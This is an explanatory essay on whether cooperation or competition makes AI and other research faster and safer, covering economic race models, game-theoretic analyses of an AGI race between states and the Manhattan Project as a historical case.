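# Cooperation and competition in AI research: which is faster and which is safer

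## What cooperation and competition mean in research, and how they are compared

Research groups that work on the same problem can compete, cooperate, or do both. In artificial intelligence (AI), the leading companies mostly compete. Each uses its own staff, money and computing power to train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. Several aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do essentially all the intellectual work that people do. Critics want the companies to accept common rules on safety or pace, or want states to build advanced AI together in one project, often modeled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Defenders of competition reply that a joint effort would be slow and that less careful rivals would overtake it.

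Both camps rely on claims about research in general, which can be tested against decades of cases from physics, biology and computing. But these cases are easy to misread because "cooperation" can mean several different things.

### The arrangements

In *open rivalry*, each team pays for its own work and keeps its methods to itself. These teams may race, meaning they work faster or take less care because a rival might finish first. *Rivals who publish* can compete just as hard for credit or customers, but they release methods or results that the others can use. Economists use the term *spillover* for the part of one team's research that others get without paying.

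A *research consortium* is a body through which separate firms or institutes, often competitors, share some of their research. The U.S. *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993*, which began as a 1984 statute, defines such joint ventures. Members may analyse, experiment, build and test prototypes, and exchange research data together. Courts must consider whether the venture is reasonable before they condemn it under antitrust law. The definition excludes any agreement that restricts members' other research, unless the venture reasonably needs the restriction to protect proprietary information. Members can therefore still compete with each other outside the consortium.

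A *coordination agreement* is a rule about safety or pace that separate developers accept while each keeps its own project. An example would be a promise among AI companies to pause training when a model crosses a danger threshold. Such a promise restricts what each company does in its own laboratory, so it gets little protection from the statute that covers consortia. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust action may deter companies even from demonstrably beneficial cooperation.

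A *pooled project* goes furthest: several parties combine money, staff and equipment in one organisation to build one thing.

Most real cases mix forms of cooperation and competition. Felstead lists ways AI companies could work together, including joint safety testing, reporting incidents to each other, sharing computing power for safety work and agreeing to pauses. Two companies could do all of that and still compete for every customer. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers, as one exit route, a single global AI project with restrictions still in force on everyone outside it, which is a pooled project inside a coordination agreement. Consortia can also compete with one another. Kamien and Zang (1993), in *Competing Research Joint Ventures*, showed that in some circumstances two rival joint ventures lead to lower product prices than one covering the whole industry.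 Astronomers interviewed for *Insights into the effects of indicators on knowledge production in Astronomy* (2018) described competing collaborations that were keen to check each other's results.

### Three teams, one problem

The best argument for having several teams is that nobody knows in advance which approach will work. Suppose that three teams try three different approaches, each with a 30% chance of success, and that the approaches succeed or fail independently. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If all three teams instead try the same approach, they all succeed or all fail depending on whether the idea is sound, so the chance stays at about 30% and the extra teams add very little.

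If N independent approaches each fail with probability q, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − q^N. This formula is central to the planning model in Scherer's *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (2011), and it applies whether or not the teams are rivals. If three approaches each have a 30% chance of success, a pooled project that funds all three has a 66% chance that at least one succeeds. If it funds only one from the start, its chance is 30%, unless the concentrated money improves that approach's prospects. The money would have to more than double the approach's chance of success to match funding all three.

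Rivalry does not guarantee the 66% either. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1987) models two firms that each choose a research project, where only the better result has any value to society and only the winner gets paid. The firms choose projects that are too similar. If one firm moved away from its rival's approach, society would benefit, because the rival would be more likely to succeed when that firm failed. But the firm earns nothing from its rival's success, so it ignores this benefit when choosing a project. In the example above, if two of the three teams choose the same approach, the chance of success falls from 66% to 51%. The model is idealised, since it assumes two identical firms and a winner who collects the full social value of the discovery, and Dasgupta and Maskin still hold that parallel research need not be wasteful.

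Parallel attempts cost money, though less than one might think. Scherer reworks an example from the economist Richard Nelson, in which an air force wants a new fighter. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 0.4 probability of being a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise, it needs another $100 million and 50 months.

| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected time |
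|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90 million | 58 months |
| Two at once | $88 million | 50.8 months |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months |

Building two prototypes at once is cheaper and faster than building one, but building more than two saves further time only at a higher cost. A single customer buys all the attempts in this example, so no race is needed. A planner who controls every attempt can also space them out, which rivals have no reason to do. In another of Scherer's examples, each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the planner wants to be 95% sure of at least one success within six periods. The cheapest schedule starts with 6 attempts and builds up to 17 in the last period if nothing has worked by then.

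*The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) argues that parallel paths are most clearly justified when the advance sought is large, when it is unclear which alternative is best, and when prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. The last condition matters a good deal for "big science", where building several giant particle accelerators to compare designs would be too expensive.

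### The prize for finishing first

Competition also works through the reward. In Dasgupta and Maskin's model, firms that fear losing spend more on research than is efficient and so aim at faster progress. This favours competition if only speed matters. The model cannot show whether people under this pressure work harder or stop checking their work.

Tiokhin and Derex (2019), in *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game*, studied that question with students in a laboratory. Players clicked on tiles in a grid of 25 to reveal whether each was blue or yellow, then guessed which colour was in the majority. Some players gained a point for each right guess and lost one for each wrong guess. Others played against the record of an earlier participant, and scored nothing on a grid if that opponent had already got it right. Players with an opponent revealed fewer tiles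 before guessing and were less accurate. In a second version, players had to solve a sum before each click, so they could go faster by working harder. Tiokhin and Derex found no evidence that competition made them do so, though they call that result inconclusive. The short game leaves out most of what scientists do, but it does show that rewarding priority can make people rush without visibly working harder.

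In *The culture of scientific research*, a British survey, scientists thought that competition for jobs and funding both brings out the best in people and encourages poor practice. Of those who commented on its effects on scientists, 29% mentioned problems such as rushing, weaker methods or corner-cutting.

Competition also encourages secrecy. In interviews for *How Do Scientists Define Openness?*, biomedical researchers who work with animals said they felt pressure to withhold materials or share them selectively, for fear that another group would publish first. Researchers in the less crowded plant sciences worried less. Secrecy leads to duplicated work, since a team that doesn't know a rival's approach failed may well try it too.

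Boudreau and Lakhani compared early and late sharing in an online software tournament in computational biology, where some contestants disclosed their work as they went along and others only at the end. According to the Innovation Growth Lab's summary of *"Open" Disclosure of Innovations, Incentives and Follow-on Reuse*, disclosure at the end brought more entrants, more effort and more varied approaches, although much of the effort went into weak ones. Early disclosure steered people towards improving existing solutions and narrowed the search. The Innovation Growth Lab therefore suggests sharing early where an effective solution is already known, and late where there is none.

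### Sharing the bill

*Cooperative R&D*, a Congressional Research Service briefing for American legislators, describes the arguments for and against joint research ventures. Supporters say that members can buy equipment together that none could afford alone, and can avoid paying more than once for the same routine work. Opponents say that joint ventures weaken the competition on which innovation depends.

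Economic theory supports each side under different conditions. Kamien, Muller and Zang (1992), in *Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels*, compared firms that research separately with firms in a joint venture. If members share results but each decides how much research to do, technology improves less than it would without a venture, probably because each member can wait for the others to do the work. A consortium that only shares results may therefore be slower than competition. If members also set their research plans together, the venture gives consumers and producers the greatest combined benefit in most of the cases studied.

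The comparison also depends on money. In the model in *Research Joint Ventures* (2022), a joint venture is more likely to innovate than firms working separately whenever the firms compete weakly in the product market. When they compete harder, each has a lot to gain by getting ahead of the others, which can make separate research more likely to succeed. But if budgets are very tight, rivals spend more than a joint venture would and succeed less often.

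Pooled projects have delays of their own. Members must agree before the project can change its plans, and any of them may refuse. States that fund the project often expect contracts for their own suppliers in return, so managers divide the work by country when they would rather give it to the best supplier. The length of these delays depends on the project's charter, and a director with full authority over design and purchasing could avoid much of them.

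### Faster, keeping up, and safer

People who disagree about cooperation are often answering different questions. Some ask whether the whole field moves faster, others whether the cooperative project keeps up with its rivals, and others whether the result is safer. Cooperation can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

A project that publishes everything may speed up the whole field and still fall behind, because competitors can combine its results with their own private work. A pooled project that hires the best people away from ten laboratories may take the lead without speeding up the field. How much keeping up matters is disputed. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use "AGI Racing" for the view that it is in the interest of major actors, especially powerful nations, to speed up so that they reach AGI first. They doubt that the winner would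 completely dominate the losers, and they argue that racing would greatly increase the risk of catastrophe. If the winner would not dominate completely, coming second could be acceptable for a cooperative project.

Faster development can also directly reduce safety. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) models the share of safety knowledge developers gain as 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the time they spend on safety research before deployment and λ is how quickly they learn. For example, if λ is 0.5 per year, two years of safety research yield 63% of what there is to learn, and one year yields 39%. If cooperation lets two companies finish a year sooner and they take that year out of safety research, it has made the outcome worse. The paper concludes that cooperation which accelerates development raises total expected damage unless the partners pay a fee that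 reflects the harm to others.

Slower progress is not necessarily safer, because a delay helps only if someone uses the extra time to reduce risks. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) also cautions that cooperation between rival states carries risks even when it is limited to safety research.

### The comparison nobody can run

To claim that cooperation sped a project up or slowed it down is to compare it with a history that did not happen. For example, James Watson and Francis Crick feared that Linus Pauling would discover the structure of DNA before they did, and many people credit the race for their speed. *Beyond Open Big Data* argues that open collaboration with Pauling, Rosalind Franklin and Maurice Wilkins might well have been quicker, and points out that Watson and Crick found the structure only after seeing Franklin's data without authorisation.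 The biologist Peter Medawar, whom Dasgupta and Maskin quote, was sure that somebody else, probably Pauling, would have found the same structure very soon, which would mean that Watson and Crick brought the discovery forward only a little. We don't know how long a collaboration would have taken.

Selection makes the problem worse. If, as supporters told the Congressional Research Service, joint ventures take on work too expensive for any one company, the pooled projects in the historical record include an unusual share of the hardest and costliest problems. A straight comparison of delays and overruns will make cooperation look slower than it is. The record also makes competition look better than it is because, as Dasgupta and Maskin note, historians of science seldom report the teams that lost. Those teams' wasted years go uncounted, while a pooled project's failed components are included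 in its accounts.

Experiments avoid this difficulty because the experimenter decides who competes, but they use small tasks. For projects as large as an accelerator or a frontier model, the most informative cases are those in which two differently organized groups worked on the same problem at the same time, or in which a rival appeared or dropped out partway through.

### When rivals cooperate on safety

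In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, ask when competing developers will take more care. The three researchers fear a "race to the bottom", which Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had modelled formally. In such a race, one company cuts its safety work to gain speed, and the others cut theirs to keep their place. All of them end up in roughly the positions they would have held anyway, but with more dangerous products. The paper defines "cooperating" as keeping up an acceptable level of investment in safety, security and social impact. Companies can do this without merging or even liking each other, and they can go on competing over everything else.

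Let *a* be the value to a company when both it and its rival take care, *b* when it alone takes care, *c* when only the rival does, and *d* when neither does. Let *p* be its confidence that the rival will take care. Cooperation is then rational when

p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d.

Askell and colleagues' five conditions correspond to the five letters. With the invented values a = 10, b = 0, c = 8 and d = 4, the company should cooperate only if it is more than 67% confident that its rival will cooperate.

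| Condition | Meaning | Example | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | *p* is high | *p* rises from 60% to 70% | 67%, now met |
| Shared upside | mutual care is worth more | *a* rises from 10 to 12 | 50% |
| Low exposure | being the only careful one costs less | *b* rises from 0 to 2 | 50% |
| Low advantage | exploiting a careful rival pays less | *c* falls from 8 to 6 | 50% |
| Shared downside | mutual carelessness is worse | *d* falls from 4 to 2 | 50% |

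If *c* were 12, so that a company gained more by cheating a careful rival than from mutual care, no amount of trust would secure cooperation in a single encounter unless somebody changed the payoffs. Liability law and regulation do this by making carelessness expensive. That is how Askell and colleagues explain why drug companies, which also gain from speed, do not generally race to the bottom. Repeated dealings help too, because a company that cheats can expect retaliation later. Cooperation is harder when two front-runners are close together, since a small saving on safety might decide who leads. Trust grows when a company lets others see what it is doing, because this gives them a reason to reciprocate, and suspicion spreads in the same way.

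The analysis assumes that being first is worth a good deal, which Askell and colleagues acknowledge may be false for AI. Late entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and if those advantages are large, companies have less reason to cut corners on safety. Askell and colleagues also acknowledge that real cooperation comes in degrees, and that a company may neglect safety without deciding to. Its rivals may be unable to tell from outside whether it has kept its word.

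## What formal models of technology races predict

Economists have modelled research races since at least the 1970s. In a typical model, several firms pursue the same invention and the first to succeed gets a patent. Rivals can together spend more than is best for society, as in Dasgupta and Maskin's model.

Suppose a drug is worth $100 million, both to society and to whoever patents it. One laboratory working alone has a 60% chance of finding it, at a cost of $35 million. If a second, equally good laboratory joins with an independent approach, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to 84%. The extra 24 percentage points are worth $24 million to society, less than the $35 million the second laboratory spends. But the second laboratory has a 42% chance of winning the patent, and that chance is worth $42 million, so it joins anyway. Of that $42 million, $18 million comes out of the first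 laboratory's expected winnings.

In Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), each firm makes one investment at the start, and a bigger investment brings the discovery sooner on average. When another firm enters, each firm invests less because it is less likely to win, but the invention still tends to arrive earlier. Lee and Wilde (1980) reformulated the model so that firms pay for research as they go and stop once one of them wins. An extra rival then makes each firm spend faster, because a slow firm is more likely to lose and spending ends with the race. Both models suggest that competition speeds up invention but wastes resources. They also assume that the winner collects the invention's full value. If society gains much more than the winner does, rivals may spend too little.

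Rivals in these models learn nothing from one another, but d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, let research leak between two firms that sell the same product. When one firm's research cuts its own cost by $1 per unit, its rival's cost falls by β dollars, where β, the spillover, is between 0 and 1. The rival loses sales because the first firm has become cheaper, and gains sales because its own costs have fallen. In their simple market, a firm's output responds twice as strongly to its own cost as to its competitor's, so the net effect on the rival is proportional to 2β − 1, and the rival benefits only if β is above one half.

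A firm that sets its research budget alone ignores this effect. Firms that set their budgets together take it into account, so they do more research than they would separately if β is above one half, and less if it is below. The exact threshold depends on the model's market, but the reasoning applies more widely. Separate firms do too little research when ideas leak easily, because others get much of the benefit, while firms that plan together may agree to spend less on competing when ideas stay secret. Other companies can use almost all of the safety research that an AI company publishes, which is a reason to expect AI companies to do more of it if they plan it jointly.

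### A race in which safety costs speed

The worst outcome in the patent models is wasted money. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) added the possibility that the winner's invention causes a disaster.

Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works as intended with probability equal to the winner's *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster. For example, a team with capability 0.9 and safety 0.8 scores 0.1. It loses to a team with capability 0.7 and safety 0.5, which scores 0.2 and builds an AI with a 50% chance of causing a disaster.

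A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

Take two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can win only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth almost *s* − Δ to the laggard, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). So the laggard undercuts the leader whenever

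*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

The safest level at which the leader still wins is therefore Δ/*e*, capped at 1. With a lead of 0.3 and *e* = 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If *e* is 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. If the leader in this friendlier race chose 0.8 instead, the laggard could win with a safety level just under 0.5, which would be worth more to it than the 0.4 it would get from losing.

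Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability, and teams that do not know even that. A team in complete ignorance weighs a small cut in safety, ε, as follows. The cut raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth *se* more than losing. It also adds ε to the chance of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. These effects balance at *s* = μ/(*en*). The formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ is 1:

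| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity increases the danger, and so do more teams in every case shown here. But more teams can reduce the danger when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. With μ = 6 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster is about 2% for two teams and 0.5% for five. Only weak teams cut corners here, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one.

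More surprisingly, complete ignorance is the safest condition, because a team that cannot tell whether it is ahead or behind gains less from taking risks. Which of the other two conditions is safer varies. In the table, public knowledge is never worse than private knowledge. But if μ is 4 and *e* is 1, two teams face an 8% chance of disaster when each knows only its own capability, and 23% when both know everything. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to complete ignorance, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies that now test their models on the same public benchmarks know much more about one another.

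These results are about knowing how capable rivals are. Askell and colleagues argue that openness about precautions builds trust, and a company could reveal its safety work without revealing how far ahead it is.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, but in their model the effect on safety depends on which teams merge. If three bitter rivals have publicly known capabilities of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5, the leader is ahead by 0.1, so the chance of disaster is 90%. If the top two merge and keep a capability of 1.0, their lead grows to 0.5 and the chance falls to 50%. If the bottom two merge instead and reach 1.0, nobody has a lead and disaster is certain. A pooled project formed to catch up with the leader could therefore make the race more dangerous.

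The model determines who wins the race and how carefully, but not when, so it cannot show whether a merged project would be slower than the rivals it replaced.

### Changing the assumptions

The scoring rule assumes that a team loses one unit of speed for each unit of safety it adds. People who think that companies may compete to be safer reject this, because customers also pay for reliability. To include their claim in the model, let *k* be the amount a team's score falls for each unit of safety, after counting the customers and staff that safety attracts. The leader's safety level becomes Δ/(*ke*), again with a ceiling of 1. In the example with a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, halving *k* from 1 to 0.5 doubles safety from 0.3 to 0.6. If the gains from safety fully offset the lost speed, *k* is zero and every team takes full precautions.

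Competition probably improves some kinds of safety. Buyers notice when a model gives wrong answers or leaks their data, and they can switch to another supplier. They cannot easily detect a small chance of catastrophe, and most of the people it would harm are not customers. Competition may therefore improve everyday reliability but do little to prevent the disasters that Armstrong and colleagues had in mind.

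A less realistic assumption is that the highest score always wins, however small the margin. Two exactly equal teams then take no precautions, even if their enmity is slight. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. A state that leads by *x*, after subtracting its spending on safety, wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*mx*)), where *m* measures how decisive a lead is. With a lead of 0.1, the leader's chance of winning is 52% if *m* is 1, 65% if *m* is 6 and 99% if *m* is 50. As *m* grows without limit, the leader's safety level in this model approaches Δ/*e*, as Armstrong and colleagues found in theirs.

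Emery-Xu and colleagues find that luck usually makes a race safer, since cutting corners gives a smaller advantage. Luck also affects whether a race is safer when states know each other's capabilities. Two states that learn this may discover that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and cut safety sharply. Public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge if small leads are decisive, because the danger from close races then outweighs the benefit when states are far apart. Otherwise, public knowledge is safer. In the case they plot, the switch occurs at *m* = 6.

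They illustrate these effects with Cold War history. In the late 1950s the U.S. Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviets had only 4. Better information might have prevented that rush. In the case of Sputnik, however, new information sped up the race. The satellite's launch in October 1957 revealed that the race was close and prompted President Eisenhower to give new priority to a delayed satellite programme. Both episodes show governments speeding up on news of a rival, but they are weaker evidence that governments took fewer precautions, which is what the model is about.

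Armstrong and colleagues also assume that only the winner can cause a disaster, but a losing company's model might be dangerous too. When Emery-Xu and colleagues make the risk depend on the loser's precautions as well, both sides become less careful, because each bears the whole burden of its own caution and gets only part of the benefit. If both sides' precautions count equally and enmity is at its maximum, two states that do not know their capabilities choose half as much safety as they otherwise would.

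Waiting can also make a technology safer, because it gives states time to learn how to limit the risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models when states deploy a technology before they have learned this. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is far behind, the laggard holds off unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close, it gambles on an unsafe version, and the danger falls once it catches up. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, a smaller lead always means less safety. Whether helping a laggard catch up is wise therefore depends on how hostile the rivals are and how much the laggard could gain by gambling.

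*Safety Not Guaranteed* also finds that safety improvements can encourage riskier choices that cancel some or all of the benefit. For example, suppose two states have a powerful system with a 40% chance of disaster and a weaker one with a 5% chance, and both use the weaker one. If research cuts the powerful system's risk to 15%, both may switch to it, which triples the risk of each deployment. Economists call this risk compensation. Shared safety research may therefore need to come with limits on what the partners deploy.

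Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, describe a bargain in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees in return not to pursue one type of technology. The bargain can hold without an outside enforcer because both sides do better by keeping it. But when the rewards of being ahead are high, it works only if the gap between the two is within certain limits.

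All these models are thought experiments. Nobody has measured the enmity between two AI developers, or how much a given precaution slows a developer down. The models are more useful for showing which facts matter than for predicting the chance of a disaster.

### Is racing in a state's own interest?

Some people accept that a race is dangerous and still want their country to join it. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum trace the case for racing to four assumptions: that AGI is feasible soon, that it will give whoever controls it a *decisive strategic advantage* (enough superiority to dominate the world), that a nation's security depends on who gets this advantage, and that others are racing or soon will be. A state that believes all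 four may think that holding back would give the advantage to a rival.

Supporters of racing also defend it on safety grounds. They argue that researchers need advanced systems to study how to control them, and may need those systems' help with the research. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essays on AGI reportedly influenced policy circles in Washington, argued that with a healthy lead, the United States could use part of it to take extra precautions when they mattered most. *Racing to the Precipice* partly supports this reasoning, since a bigger lead in its model allows the leader to be safer. But teams in that model receive their capabilities by chance, whereas a state has to race to build its lead, and the lead may never grow if its rival speeds up in response.

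Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, raise further doubts about Aschenbrenner's plan. The plan requires China not to attack before the United States reaches superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. It also requires an American government that would give up some of its lead for safety, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration. They add that an American monopoly might help a dictator take power in the United States.

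Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a game between two states to argue against racing. They start with payoffs that reflect the view of those who favour racing, then revise them in three steps.

| Payoff to a state | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Doubting that the winner will dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
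| Adding the gains from cooperation and deterrence | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The original game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint. The first revision accounts for the dangers of speed. A race cuts the time for safety research and leaves too little for laws and treaties. A state that is racing also cannot easily stop when tests show that a system is unsafe, so testing loses much of its value.

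The next change reflects doubts about how much the winner would gain. A country with AI at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but have little advantage over one at level 29. Rivals can stay close by stealing model weights, which AI companies cannot yet protect from the most capable states, or by sabotaging the leader's data centres. An *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems rapidly build better ones, might open a larger gap, but it would also make the leading state more likely to lose control of its own systems, and with them its advantage.

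The final change turns the game into a stag hunt, in which each state does best by holding back if it expects the other to do the same. Askell and colleagues' formula implies that a state with these payoffs should hold back if it is more than 33% confident that its rival will too. The 33% is only an illustration, since Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into the exact numbers.

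Before that last step, a state gains nothing by holding back. It does equally well either way if its rival holds back, and does worse by holding back if its rival races. On these payoffs, the dangers of racing and the doubts about the prize are therefore not enough to make restraint the better choice. Mutual restraint must also become more valuable, which requires agreements that states can verify and enforce, or a credible threat against anyone who races ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer cooperation and remain unsure about deterrence, because threats to attack data centres could lead to nuclear war. They also note that human extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival. If so, a shared race could be worth less than 0, and a state might do better to hold back even if its rival races.

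They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race regardless, a case they consider unrealistic because each state's choice affects the other's. In 2025 they argued that no race between states was under way, since governments were investing little in frontier AI, researchers moved freely between countries and many leading models had open weights. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, still find it far from clear that the United States and China are racing to superintelligence. They note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports to China, and that China does not appear, at least in public, to be trying to get there first. This evidence concerns governments, but companies can race for customers and investors whether or not their governments are racing, and the safety models apply to companies too.

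The triple risk in Rendall and colleagues' title is that a state may lose the race, start a war or lose control of the AI. Two of the three authors also wrote the 2025 paper, so this one does not provide independent support, but it adds a danger that the safety models leave out. In those models, a laggard can only cut corners or accept defeat, whereas a real state could attack. AI capabilities are harder to count than missiles, so two governments may each believe that they would win a war. Fear of an imminent breakthrough could also make a first strike more tempting. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and will hesitate to attack a nuclear power over a computing project.

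They see more promise in sharing safety research, because no state benefits when its rival loses control of an AI. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing most safety research would carry a greater risk of compensation than sharing the locks did, because a method for controlling AI may persuade both sides to deploy a more powerful system, whereas a lock makes an existing weapon harder to misuse.

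## The atomic bomb: a pooled project and a supposed rival

The Manhattan Project, a pooled project run by the United States with British and Canadian help, built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945. For much of that time, its leaders thought they were racing Germany. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, calls the period something of a natural experiment because the United States, Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan all tried to build a bomb.

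### From two programmes to one

Britain led at first. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need only 1 to 10 kilograms of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. Other physicists had assumed it would take tons. In July 1941 Britain's MAUD Committee reported that a bomb was feasible, perhaps within two years.

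A badly run committee with little money led the American effort. Its head, Lyman Briggs, filed the MAUD report without showing it to his scientists. Ord adds that for two years the Americans did not consider a bomb that used fast neutrons, although one using slow neutrons would fizzle before much of the uranium had reacted. They learned of the problem and its solution from the British. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States in August 1941 to find out why nobody had answered the report, and his visit helped persuade the US government to commit to the effort.

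President Roosevelt proposed a joint effort that October. Churchill took until December to reply, and the programmes stayed separate. By mid-1942 the Americans were ahead, and the British minister in charge warned Churchill that Britain's early work was "a dwindling asset" in any merger. James Conant, the president of Harvard and a senior adviser on the bomb, opposed any merger. *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2012) reproduces a letter from December 1942 in which Conant argued that the United States should share only what would help win the current war, and that secrets would be easier to keep without the British.

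Roosevelt agreed to restrict the exchange, and both sides suffered. A British and Canadian laboratory in Montreal lost access to information it needed to design a reactor. Britain stopped sending scientists to America, which slowed some of the work there. British officials then estimated that building their own bomb would require an enrichment plant costing up to £50 million, a reactor that might take five years to build, and 20,000 workers. They doubted that the bomb would be ready in time to affect the war in Europe.

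Roosevelt and Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement on 19 August 1943. *Quebec Agreement* (1943), published by Atomic Archive, states that pooling the two countries' "brains and resources" may bring the bomb sooner, and that building large plants on both sides of the Atlantic would be wasteful. Each government promised not to use the bomb against the other, or against anyone else without the other's consent. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would agree the programme of work and allocate scarce materials.

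In practice Britain joined an American project. The committee met only eight times in two years. Scientists working on the same topic could exchange information freely, but the agreement left exchanges about large plants to "ad hoc arrangements". General Leslie Groves, the American army engineer in charge, used these to limit what the British learned. Several leading British scientists arrived on the day of the signing but had nothing to do and went home, because the two sides did not settle the detailed rules until December.

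*The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) puts the project's cost through the end of 1945 at $1.89 billion, or about $30 billion in 2012 money. About 80% went to plants that produced uranium-235 and plutonium, and only 4% to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. The workforce peaked at 125,310, but turnover was high, and Wellerstein estimates on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog that about half a million people had worked on the bomb by August 1945.

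### Several routes at once

The pooled project still tried several methods at once. It pursued both uranium-235 and plutonium, an artificial element made in reactors, because a bomb could use either. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest, so engineers had to separate it using a tiny difference in weight. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) counts seven separation methods under consideration in 1941. Three of them eventually produced material for the bomb.

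| Method | How it works | Plant and cost | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge | Spinning gas pushes heavier molecules outwards | No production plant | Engineers gave up after practical troubles |
| Gaseous diffusion | Lighter molecules pass more quickly through a porous barrier | K-25, $512 million | A working barrier came late |
| Electromagnetic | A magnetic field bends the path of lighter particles more | Y-12, $478 million | It worked, but at a high cost per unit of enrichment |
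| Thermal diffusion | Lighter molecules drift towards the hot side of a column | S-50, $16 million | Officials rejected it twice, then revived it in 1944 |

The Department of Energy's *K-25 Gaseous Diffusion Plant* says that in 1940 the centrifuge and gaseous diffusion looked like the most promising methods for large-scale production. A planner who had backed either one alone would probably have had no uranium bomb in August 1945. Ord thinks centrifuges could have worked during the war, but the engineers committed too early to one basic design. Small teams got centrifuges working after the war, and the machines proved about 50 times as efficient as the other methods.

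Gaseous diffusion had no usable barrier in late summer 1943, so the planners cut the part of K-25 meant for the last stages of enrichment and doubled the capacity of Y-12, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The barrier was still causing trouble in the summer of 1944, when they returned to thermal diffusion, according to the K-25 History Center's *Power House Area / S-50*. Groves gave a contractor ninety days to build a plant of 2,142 columns, though the pilot plant had only 100, according to the Department of Energy. The plant saved only a week on the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, according to an estimate in Wikipedia's *S-50 (Manhattan Project)*.

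The three methods were more useful together than any of them was alone. In the final arrangement, according to the National Park Service's *Enriching Uranium*, S-50 raised the share of uranium-235 to as much as 0.9%, K-25 raised it to as much as 23% as more of the plant came into use, and Y-12 raised it to as much as 90%. Lenfle concludes that managers who try several approaches can combine them or add new ones along the way instead of choosing only one. Companies competing for a patent would have found it hard to link their plants like this.

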